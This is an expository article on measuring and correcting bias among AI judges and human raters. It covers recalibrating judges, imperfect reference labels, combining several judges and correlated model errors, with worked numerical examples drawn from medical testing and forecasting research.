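Recalibrated judges can agree on how many items to pass and still disagree about which ones. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, October 2026) measured this disagreement among 880 judges, created by combining 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules. Each judge read transcripts of 189 interviews and filled in a standard depression questionnaire on each participant's behalf. A score of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen. Lin compared the judges' results with the participants' own answers, by which 30.2% screened positive.

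Among the 540 judges with an AUROC of at least 0.70, random pairs disagreed on an average of 40% of the participants. A typical version of Qwen2.5 7B and one of Mistral 7B ranked participants about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Yet per 100 people, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30 positives, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one. Reversing only the order of the answer letters changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

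Most of this disagreement came from differences in leniency, which recalibration can address. Lin repeatedly drew 40 participants as a calibration set, kept the judges with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on that set, and tested five rules on the remaining participants. The sensitivity and specificity figures are medians across judges.

| Rule | Two judges disagree | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
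|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the mean error | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Straight line | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% | 89% |
| Match the share of positives | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Setting each judge's cutoff to match the share of positives in the calibration set halved the disagreement. An accuracy of 75% is only a small improvement over flagging nobody, which would be right about 70% of the time. Low disagreement can also be misleading. The judges disagreed least with the straight line, partly because they flagged fewer people, but the median judge then missed more than half of the positives.

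More labels did not resolve the remaining disagreement. With matched shares, it was 22% with 20 labels and 20% with either 40 or 80. The judges ranked people differently, and shifting a judge's scores or changing the cutoff does not change that judge's ranking. When Lin used the whole group's labels to pick accurate judges and had each flag exactly as many people as had screened positive, two judges still disagreed on 18% of participants. Two random selections of that size would differ on 42%.

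These recalibration results are exploratory, although they were almost the same in a second set of 86 interviews. Lin had registered a different prediction, that isotonic regression with 40 labels would at least halve the gap between the largest and smallest shares flagged by different judges. That prediction failed, as the gap fell only from 100 percentage points to 58. The judges were small models, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first, so stronger judges may disagree less.

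A clinic could have a clinician decide the cases closest to a judge's cutoff. When each recalibrated judge left out those cases and decided only the other 71%, its accuracy rose from 75% to 82%. But it detected only 48% of the positives among the cases it decided, and the clinician would not review the ones it missed.

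## When the human reference is biased too

All of these corrections pull the judge's scores toward the reference labels. If the people who wrote the labels made mistakes, the corrected scores contain those mistakes too. How much harm this does depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose again that 60 of 100 answers are right, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Human raters label a random sample of the answers and get a random 10% of the labels wrong. Per 100 answers, they mark 54 of the 60 right answers as right, along with 4 of the 40 wrong ones. Perfectly correcting the judge's score against these labels therefore gives 58% instead of 60%, and collecting more labels of the same quality only brings the estimate closer to 58%.

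Measured against these labels, the judge also looks worse than it is, with an apparent sensitivity of 0.86 and specificity of 0.61. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) mentions the same problem in medicine, where computer diagnosis appears less accurate than it is if researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. The Rogan-Gladen correction also loses one of its advantages, because its result now depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration set. If half of the calibration answers are right, the same 10% of wrong labels produces a corrected rate of 62.5%.

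Random label errors do limited damage, though. If 10% of the human labels are wrong at random, systems that are right 60% and 70% of the time get corrected rates of 58% and 66%, so they stay in the right order. Having three independent raters vote on each answer would reduce the error rate to 2.8% and bring the first system's corrected rate to 59.4%.

Errors that the raters share with the judge are worse. Suppose that ten of the 40 wrong answers sound so confident that both the raters and the judge pass them. The raters make no other mistakes, and the judge passes two other wrong answers, so its true error rates are the same as before. The raters now label 70% of the answers right. The judge passes 64 of the 70 answers labeled right and fails 28 of the 30 labeled wrong, so its J appears to be 0.85 when it is really 0.6. The correction moves its pass rate from 66% to 70%, further from the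 true 60%. Adding raters with the same weakness would make the wrong figure look more certain.

Calibrating a judge against human raters can't detect a bias they share because it only corrects the differences between them. For example, calibrating the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested would stop them from picking the longer answer more often than humans do, but it would not show how much of the human preference for length is a bias.

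An experiment can detect a shared bias if it changes only a feature that should not matter. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 AI models compared pairs of texts in 30 literary styles and chose the one that matched the style better. They saw each pair once with correct labels for the human and the AI text, and once with the labels swapped. Only the labels changed, so any consistent shift in the verdicts had to come from them. Both the AI models and human evaluators showed this bias, so calibrating the models against people who had seen the labels would not have removed it. Hiding the authorship from both human raters and AI judges removes the cause of the bias.

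### Raters with personal scales

Many-facet Rasch measurement assumes that a rater's severity is constant. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume much less. Each rater may use any personal scale that gives better items higher scores.

Suppose a strict reviewer would give a weak paper a 4 and a good paper a 5, while a lenient reviewer would give them a 6 and an 8. Each reviewer reads one paper, and a coin toss decides which. The lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so choosing the higher-scoring paper is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between the scores is informative, because it is four points (8 against 4) when the good paper scores higher and only one point (6 against 5) when the weak one does.

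Wang and Shah use this gap, d, in a randomized rule, which picks the paper with the higher score with probability

½ + ½ × d/(1 + d).

This probability is 90% for a gap of four points and 75% for a gap of one, so the rule is right 90% of the time under one assignment and 25% under the other, or 57.5% on average. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing for any two increasing scales, and that no rule without randomness can guarantee this. When each reviewer sees only one item, comparing means or medians does not guarantee it either, however many reviewers there are.

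The rule gives up a lot of accuracy for this guarantee if the reviewers' scales happen to agree. In one simulation, when both reviewers were well calibrated, the rule was right about 62% of the time, while always choosing the higher score would have been right 100% of the time. When one reviewer was lenient, the rule was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the higher score.

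The theorem mainly shows how little anyone can learn from raters who never score the same items. Estimating each rater's severity from a few scores is risky too. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, the program chair of the ICML 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". They blame small samples for such failures. Developers can avoid much of the problem by having raters score overlapping sets of items.

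### Ratings that depend on the rater's own grade

Students tend to rate a course more highly when they get a good grade in it. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found instructors can often double their odds of a high rating by awarding As instead of Bs or Cs. The university knows every student's grade, but not how much each grade adds to the rating.

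Wang and colleagues assume only the direction of the effect. In their model, a rating is the course's quality plus a bias and some noise, and students with higher grades have a bias at least as large as students with lower grades. Their method finds the qualities and biases that best fit the ratings while keeping this order. A penalty on large biases determines how the method divides the variation between bias and noise. With no penalty, it attributes as much as possible to bias, and with an infinite penalty it returns each course's average rating. The method sets the penalty by cross-validation.

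In tests with simulated ratings, this method was more accurate than means or medians when biased students were unevenly spread across courses. It was less accurate than the mean when the ratings contained only noise, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. Wang and colleagues also simulated ratings for ten sessions of a real statistics course, using the actual distribution of grades. The method did better with grades from A+ to F than with only pass or fail, because finer grades give more information about the order of the biases.

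The approach could also work for ratings from chatbot users who score the chatbot higher when it agrees with them, because the developer can see which users it agreed with. But someone has to establish the order of the biases separately, and the method can't remove a bias that doesn't follow that order, such as prejudice against some instructors.

### Order effects

Raters who score items one after another compare each item with the ones they have already seen. Wang and Pananjady (2022) tested this in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* by asking online workers to rate the sizes of circles relative to the whole set. One group saw the same five large circles twice, in random order each time. The group's average rating fell from 7.9 out of 10 the first time to 6.8 the second.

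Another group of 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and the second smallest last. Half correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated the two in the wrong order.

Wang and Pananjady explain this with a model in which a rater scores the item in position t by taking its rank from the bottom among the t items seen so far and dividing by t + 1. The first circle therefore scores 1/2 whatever its size. The last circle ranks second from the bottom among five, so it scores 2/6 and falls below the first in the raw scores. To correct this, the method multiplies the score by 6 to recover the rank of 2, then inserts the circle second from the bottom. If raters follow the model exactly, the method recovers the true order of all items.

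Real raters have expectations before they see the first item, so the method can correct too much. When workers saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores gave a better ranking on average than the corrected ones. The correction did help with the sequence above. It also helped with the circles shown in two batches of five, once Wang and Pananjady allowed for an appropriate amount of prior experience. They recommend the method as an aid to human judgment rather than a replacement for the raw scores. Developers who collect labels can usually do something simpler and give every rater the items in a different random order, so that no item is always first.

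### Adjusting the raters behind an AI ranking

Large exam boards train their raters on a common grading guide and monitor them. AI developers often hire temporary or crowdsourced raters in smaller pools, where a few unusual raters can have more influence. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) examined how this can affect a ranking of AI systems.

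The researchers used an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on four seven-point scales. Agreement between raters was weak to moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.50. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model that also lets each rater use the scale differently, for example by avoiding very high and very low scores.

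The model T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback came first, ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters, including one who kept to the middle of the scale, had scored one of these two models.

The dataset contains no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell whether the new order is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit a separate model for each source because the data did not support a single model that included the source. A rater's severity is relative to the other raters in the same fit, so the ranking depends on the separate scales being comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept, but the study does show that using adjusted scores instead of raw ones can change which system comes first.

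Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item for such models. If all the raters prefer confident answers, the adjusted scores will still reflect that preference, just as they still reflect shared leniency.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

Medical researchers often have no reference they can treat as correct. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. They warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

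Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the accuracy of both. Researchers apply both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease. Each person gets one of four possible pairs of results. The shares of people with each pair add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers. That makes six numbers for six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of ill people in each population.

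Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

Almost nobody in the school district is ill, so a positive result on only one test is usually a false positive. The nine people there who tested positive only on the Tine test are 1.6% of the district's sample, which matches the method's estimate of that test's false positive rate. In the sanatorium, where most people are ill, a negative result on only one test is usually a missed case. The method uses all eight counts together and estimates that 2.7% of people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium are ill. It also estimates that Mantoux misses 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. An earlier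 study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture found 3.0% and 3.3%.

The equations have a second solution, in which the ill and healthy groups are swapped and every test is more likely to be positive for healthy people than for ill people. Ruling it out requires assuming that the standard test has a positive J. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) relies on the same assumption to estimate a language model's error rates from its repeated verdicts.

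A developer could treat an AI judge and a group of human raters as the two tests, and use answers from a weak and a strong system as the two populations. This assumes that the judge and the raters each have the same error rates on both sets. That assumption is doubtful if one set is harder, since a judge's J can be much lower on hard items.

The method also requires the judge's and raters' errors to be independent given the truth. For example, the judge must be equally likely to pass a wrong answer whether the raters passed it or failed it. The two then pass the same wrong answer only by coincidence, and the method can calculate how often that happens from their separate error rates. If their errors are correlated, agreement could mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake, and the method can't separate the two.

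In the earlier example, ten of 40 wrong answers fooled both evaluators because they sounded confident. Suppose the developer adds a second set in which only 20% of the answers are right, and the same share of wrong answers sounds confident. Hui and Walter's method would then estimate that about 70% and 40% of the answers are right, instead of 60% and 20%, and that the raters make almost no errors.

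Allowing for dependence adds two unknowns, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so two populations no longer provide enough numbers. A third population adds three numbers and only one unknown. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* uses three groups of people to evaluate two coronavirus tests, which gives nine numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns of the independent model and two dependence terms.

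Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests fit this description poorly, although the culture results support the estimates. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* rejects the assumption for two tests in sheep and goats because both measure the same biological process. An AI judge trained on human preferences is similarly related to human raters. A program that runs code and a person who reads it fit the assumption better.

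Two tests on machine-learning classifiers suggest caution about Hui and Walter's method. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) split a dataset of adults by sex and used the method to estimate how many earned over $50,000 and how often the classifiers erred. The income estimates were close, but none of the 95% intervals for the error rates contained the true value. On breast cancer data, the intervals contained the true error rates but missed the true share of cases in both populations. The method can also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimates that it would take 50,000 samples to measure a cattle tuberculosis test's sensitivity of 70% to within about five points.

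Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give up the independence assumption altogether, since language models share training data and methods. They prove that the verdicts alone are then compatible with any share of right answers from 0% to 100%, because the models might produce the same pattern of verdicts on right answers as on wrong ones. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then a pass rate of p implies that

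(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a.

If the pass rate is 66% and the minimums are 0.9 and 0.7, the share of right answers is between 51% and 73%. The developer still has to get the minimums from a reference they trust.

### When raters disagree about values

Some disagreement isn't error. *VetScore* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to annotators' ratings of how much harm the claims in answers to veterinary questions could do, and interpreted each annotator's severity as sensitivity to potential harm. An annotator could have a high severity because they misunderstood the scale or because they take small risks to animals more seriously, and the model doesn't separate the two.

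The same question arises when AI models differ from people. Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (correlation 0.52). Calibrating the models on human labels would lower that threshold. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the human threshold is right.

One response is to model groups of raters separately. Suppose one group finds 90% of a chatbot's jokes acceptable and another finds 40% acceptable. The average is 80% if four-fifths of the raters come from the first group, but 65% if the groups are equal in size, so a change in recruitment would look like a change in the chatbot. A judge calibrated on the 80% figure would also overstate the second group's approval by 40 points. Treating the second group as too severe and adjusting its scores upward would remove its objections from the data.

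Storing only the most common label causes a similar loss. Two comments can both get the label "toxic" even though far more raters chose it for one than for the other, as Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) instead treats each item as having a distribution of responses, and each human label as a random draw from it.

There is also a good case for a single standard. Many questions have a correct answer, and if a group of raters gets a drug dose wrong, a judge shouldn't learn their mistake as a different perspective. A grading guide can settle other questions. OpenAI's guide for the news summaries allowed at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy if a summary contained anything missing from the source, so a rater who gave such a summary a 7 broke the rule, whatever their values.

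Separate estimates for each group also need more labels. In the running example, 200 labels give a standard error of 3.5 points, but splitting them evenly among four groups raises it to about 7 points per group. Measuring disagreement on individual items takes several raters per item, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics.

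A single standard therefore makes sense where facts or an agreed rule determine the answer. Elsewhere, separate estimates for each group are worth the extra effort if the groups differ enough to change a decision. A developer who releases one chatbot to everyone must still decide how much weight to give each group. In a single pooled average, those weights depend by default on which raters were recruited.

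## Combining several biased judges

A developer who distrusts one judge can ask several and average their scores. Forecasters have combined predictions this way for decades. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors for 1953, when the two sets had mean squared errors of 196 and 188 and their plain average had 150. In July, one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so their average was 7 too high.

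### Weights from past errors

Bates and Granger based the weight of each forecast on its past errors. If two forecasts have error variances v₁ and v₂ and their errors have covariance c, the combination has the smallest variance when the first forecast gets the weight

w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

and the other gets 1 − w. In the airline data, c is about 108, so w is (188 − 108)/(196 + 188 − 216), or 0.48. That is so close to one half that the best possible weights would have lowered the squared error by only about 0.1.

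The formula assumes unbiased forecasts. If both forecasts are too high on average, every weighted average of them is also too high, so the user has to subtract each one's average error first. *A Methodology for Combining Biased Demand Forecasts* (2013) calls this correction the standard approach, although its own method did better on data from a manufacturing shop.

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan removed the bias and chose the weights in a single regression:

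outcome = a + w₁ × forecast₁ + w₂ × forecast₂ + … + error.

The constant a corrects for any constant bias, whether or not the forecasters share it. If two equally weighted judges score 0.3 too high and 0.1 too low, their average is 0.1 too high and the regression sets a to −0.1. On forecasts of hog prices, this version beat the usual practice of making the weights add up to one. Clemen (1986) replied in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* that restricting the weights can still improve predictions, and found small gains for forecasts of national output.

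With AI judges, the outcomes are reference labels, so both methods need a calibration set. The constant also can't remove a bias that varies from item to item, such as a preference for long answers.

### What a plain average removes

Suppose that five judges score answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Each scores 0.2 too high on average, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the noise of any two judges has a correlation of r, the average of k judges has noise of

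0.3 × √[(1 + (k − 1)r)/k].

| Judges | Correlation of noise | Bias | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Averaging leaves the bias at 0.2 in every row. With correlated noise, averaging five judges works nearly as well as averaging any larger number.

Averaging can remove bias if the judges err on opposite sides of the truth. If three judges score 0.2 too high and two score 0.3 too low, their average is unbiased. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) points out that errors rarely cancel like this, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information.

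Combining judges is more promising for self-preference, because each judge favours a different model. In *Language Model Council* (2024), 20 models judged one another's answers, and combining their judgments reduced this bias. Suppose five judges each add ten points to their own answers. Averaging their scores then raises each of the five models by two points, which does not change their order but gives them a small advantage over models outside the panel. Averaging does not cancel leniency in this way when most judges are lenient.

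A single broken judge can also create a bias. If four judges score an answer 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10 and the software records a fifth judge's refusal as 0, the mean drops from 7.5 to 6. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that on an unbounded scale, one judge failing in a biased way can shift a panel's mean by any amount, however large the panel. The paper recommends replacing the mean with an estimator that resists outliers. The median is a simple example, and it is 7 here. Such estimators protect against a few bad judges but not against a bias that most of the panel shares.

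Comparing each judge with the panel would also miss the bias that all five judges in the table share. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) recommends leaving a judge out of the consensus used to measure its bias, because with five judges, including it shrinks the measured bias by 20%. Leaving the judge out would still not reveal the shared bias.

### Why plain averages often beat estimated weights

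Weights fitted to past data often do worse than equal weights, even though they should do better. The economists Stock and Watson named this finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). Equal weights have remained competitive since. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average came third on yearly data in M4, a large forecasting competition.

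A plain average of the judges' scores can beat a weighted average mainly because the fitted weights are uncertain. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts that Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 how this can happen when the ideal weights are nearly equal. Suppose a developer has 30 labeled items and five judges whose scores follow a normal distribution. Fitting a constant and five weights raises the expected squared error on new items by about 26% compared with using the ideal weights. Keeping the weights equal and estimating only the panel's average bias raises it by about 3%. With 200 labeled items, the increase from fitting the constant and all five weights also falls to about 3%.

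*Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) found that correlated errors make the weights especially unstable. Two equally good judges should each get a weight of one half. If their errors are independent, a weight fitted to 30 labels has a standard error of about 0.09. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.40, and the fitted weight will often be negative or greater than one.

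*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that the best weights can change over time, leaving weights fitted to past data out of date. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers another explanation, that variation in the underlying forecasts can keep tests from detecting even large differences between sets of weights.

Weights are worth estimating when judges differ greatly in quality. If one judge has noise of 0.1 and four have independent noise of 0.5, the plain average has noise of 0.20, twice that of the best judge alone, while the ideal weights would give 0.09. A common compromise is to weight each forecaster by the inverse of its past squared error and ignore the correlations. Wang and colleagues cite large comparisons in which this did better than estimating the correlations.

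Another compromise keeps the plain average and recalibrates it. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, fit only two numbers:

corrected forecast = a + b × average forecast.

The constant removes the panel's bias, and b shrinks variation that comes from noise. In the model, if true quality varies as much as one judge's independent noise, the best b for a panel of five is 5/6. Recalibrating the panel's average this way beat fitting a regression weight for every judge in most of the simulations. On 14 real economic series, it improved on the plain average for about half, mostly where the average was biased. Recalibration is therefore a better starting point than separate weights for a developer with a few dozen labels.

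### Using the panel's last error

Liu and Vasnev noticed that the errors of the combined airline forecasts persisted from month to month, so they added half of the last error to the next forecast. In March 1953, the average forecast was 21 too low, so they raised the April forecast by 10.5, which cut its error from 20 to 9.5. Over the year, the correction lowered the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than the gain from combining the forecasts.

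They then tested the rule on a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States. Outside the COVID years, it reduced the typical error by about 15% for unemployment, economic output and industrial production, but hardly at all for inflation. However, these results use the current quarter's error, which nobody knows yet when the next forecast is due. When they used an estimate of the current quarter instead, the gain was 5% for unemployment and close to zero for the other three series. When they used only published results, the gain almost disappeared for all four.

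The order of correcting and averaging also mattered. For six forecasters of unemployment, correcting their average with the current quarter's error roughly halved its squared error. A related method that corrected each forecaster separately before averaging did 21% worse than the uncorrected mean. Liu and Vasnev attribute this to the larger number of quantities to estimate.

For the five judges with independent noise and a steady bias of 0.2, correcting by half of the last error would halve the bias to 0.1 but raise the noise from 0.13 to 0.15. The typical error would fall from 0.24 to 0.18. Correcting by the average of many past errors would work better, because it would remove nearly all of the bias and add little noise. The last error is useful mainly when the bias keeps changing and fresh labels arrive quickly.

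### How correlated language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing a panel's members with stronger models may therefore make the panel more accurate without making it more diverse.

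*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap between models and people is approximate, because some of the correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted and the human figures come from different questions.

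The most direct evidence on judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Each of three datasets supplied 1,000 items, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

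effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

For nine judges, this gives 2.2 votes, and no number of judges with the same correlation could exceed 2.6. The five judges in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 1.7 votes.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% correct | 71.8% correct |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% correct | 84.2% correct |
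| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% correct | 91.2% correct |

Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would together have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some items are ambiguous, and a judge that disagrees with most people on those may have a reasonable reading. Kohli accounted for this by grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them, but between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained on each dataset. Voting can still help a developer who has no labels to find out which judge is best on a new task. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and voting gained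 4.5 points over choosing a judge at random. The panel's models are now well behind the frontier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating evaluators' error rates without reference labels. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it works as follows.

1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional label.
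2. Calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity against these labels.
3. Use those error rates and the share of right answers to calculate the probability that each answer is right, given all the verdicts on it.
4. Recalculate the error rates with these probabilities in place of the labels, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop changing.

The method's verdict can differ from the majority's. Suppose half of the answers are right, judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and judges B and C each have 0.6 for both. If A fails an answer that B and C pass, the odds that the answer is right are (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4)² = 0.25, or a probability of 20%.

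Like Hui and Walter's method for two tests, this one assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Three judges produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, and so seven independent numbers, which is enough to estimate the seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of right answers. If the errors are independent, A agrees with B on 58% of answers and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%, and the method correctly identifies A as the most accurate.

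Now suppose that B and C always make the same mistakes, perhaps because one company trained both on the same data. A still agrees with each of them 58% of the time, but B and C agree on everything. Under the assumption of independence, this pattern implies that B and C are perfect and A is right only 58% of the time. The method therefore gives almost all the weight to the two weak judges and very little to the good one.

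Real panels are less extreme, but on Kohli's data, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy still recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when Kohli gave both methods the correct answers.

*CARE*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to model the correlation directly. It treats the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared influences such as verbosity, and separates the two without labels. Its guarantees depend on that model being right. However, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's proof implies that a method without labels needs some assumption of this kind.

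### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared voting with a correction based on human labels. They gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked each model to write feedback on the mistakes. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

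Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%. High accuracy concealed this low specificity, since a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time, while one that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

The table shows how far each method was from the true share of valid feedback.

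| Method | Human labels | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, after the same repair | Used to choose the threshold | 2.8 |
| Regression | None | 15.8 |
| Regression | Five models' feedback | 1.2 |

Missing verdicts caused most of the majority vote's error. Almost 10% of the judges' outputs had formatting errors or failed to match a piece of feedback. The vote counted feedback as valid only if at least eight judges passed it, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote against it.

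The minority veto rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid. It raised specificity from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. The veto still misses most invalid feedback, but its errors nearly cancel. Per 100 pieces of feedback, it wrongly passes about 5 and wrongly fails about 4, so its estimate of the share that is valid is about one point too high. If only 60% of the feedback were valid, the same error rates would make the estimate 25 points too high. The threshold of four therefore suits models about as good as these six, and a developer would need new labels to choose a threshold for much weaker models.

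The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of each model's feedback that is valid. It relates these to the observed pass rates with the formula behind the Rogan-Gladen correction, and assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. The 14 judges and 14 models give 196 pass rates for 42 unknowns. Without labels, the fit mostly reproduced the judges' leniency, and its error was 15.8 points, so Jain and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the values that the human labels imply. Human labels for one model were enough to match the best veto, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points.

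That last figure is less impressive than it looks. It is the average error across six tests, each holding out one model, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest error among six models. The labeled models were also very similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Guessing a held-out model's validity rate from the average of the other five, without using a judge, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression does better than that guess, but six models are too few to show how well it would work on a much better or worse model.

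The regression corrects only the averages, so the judges still share errors on individual pieces of feedback. About 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If the judges erred independently, each with a specificity of 25%, they would all miss the same invalid item less than 2% of the time. No voting rule can catch these shared mistakes, because no judge marked the feedback as invalid.

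## Doing the opposite of what a source says

Inversion means treating an evaluator's verdict as evidence for the opposite verdict. If a judge fails every right answer and passes every wrong one, for example, a developer can get a perfect judge by reversing its verdicts. Investors who buy stocks when surveys show widespread pessimism are trying to do the same thing. Inversion works only if the evaluator is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one, which is usually not true of a biased evaluator.

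### When reversing a verdict helps

Reversing a pass-or-fail judge turns its sensitivity s into 1 − s and its specificity t into 1 − t, so Youden's J becomes

(1 − s) + (1 − t) − 1 = −(s + t − 1) = −J.

The reversed verdicts are therefore better than the original ones only if J is negative.

Consider a judge that passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, much like most of the judges of programming feedback that Jain and colleagues tested. It misses three quarters of the errors, which makes it look like a good candidate for inversion. But its J is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. With 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the verdicts come out as follows:

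| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Correct verdicts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 96 | 75 | 121 of 200 | 0.21 |
| Reversed judge | 4 | 25 | 79 of 200 | −0.21 |

The judge is lenient, but it is usually right when it fails an answer. Of the 29 answers it fails, 25 are wrong. The reversed judge would pass only those 29.

Even a judge whose verdicts are mostly wrong may not be worth reversing. Suppose the same judge scores a weak system that gets 100 answers right and 900 wrong. It passes 96 of the right answers and 675 of the wrong ones, so only 321 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct. Reversing them gives 679 correct verdicts, but only because the reversed judge fails more answers. Failing every answer unread would give 900. Anyone who uses the answers that pass is worse off with the reversed judge, because only 2% of the answers it passes are right, compared with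 12% for the original.

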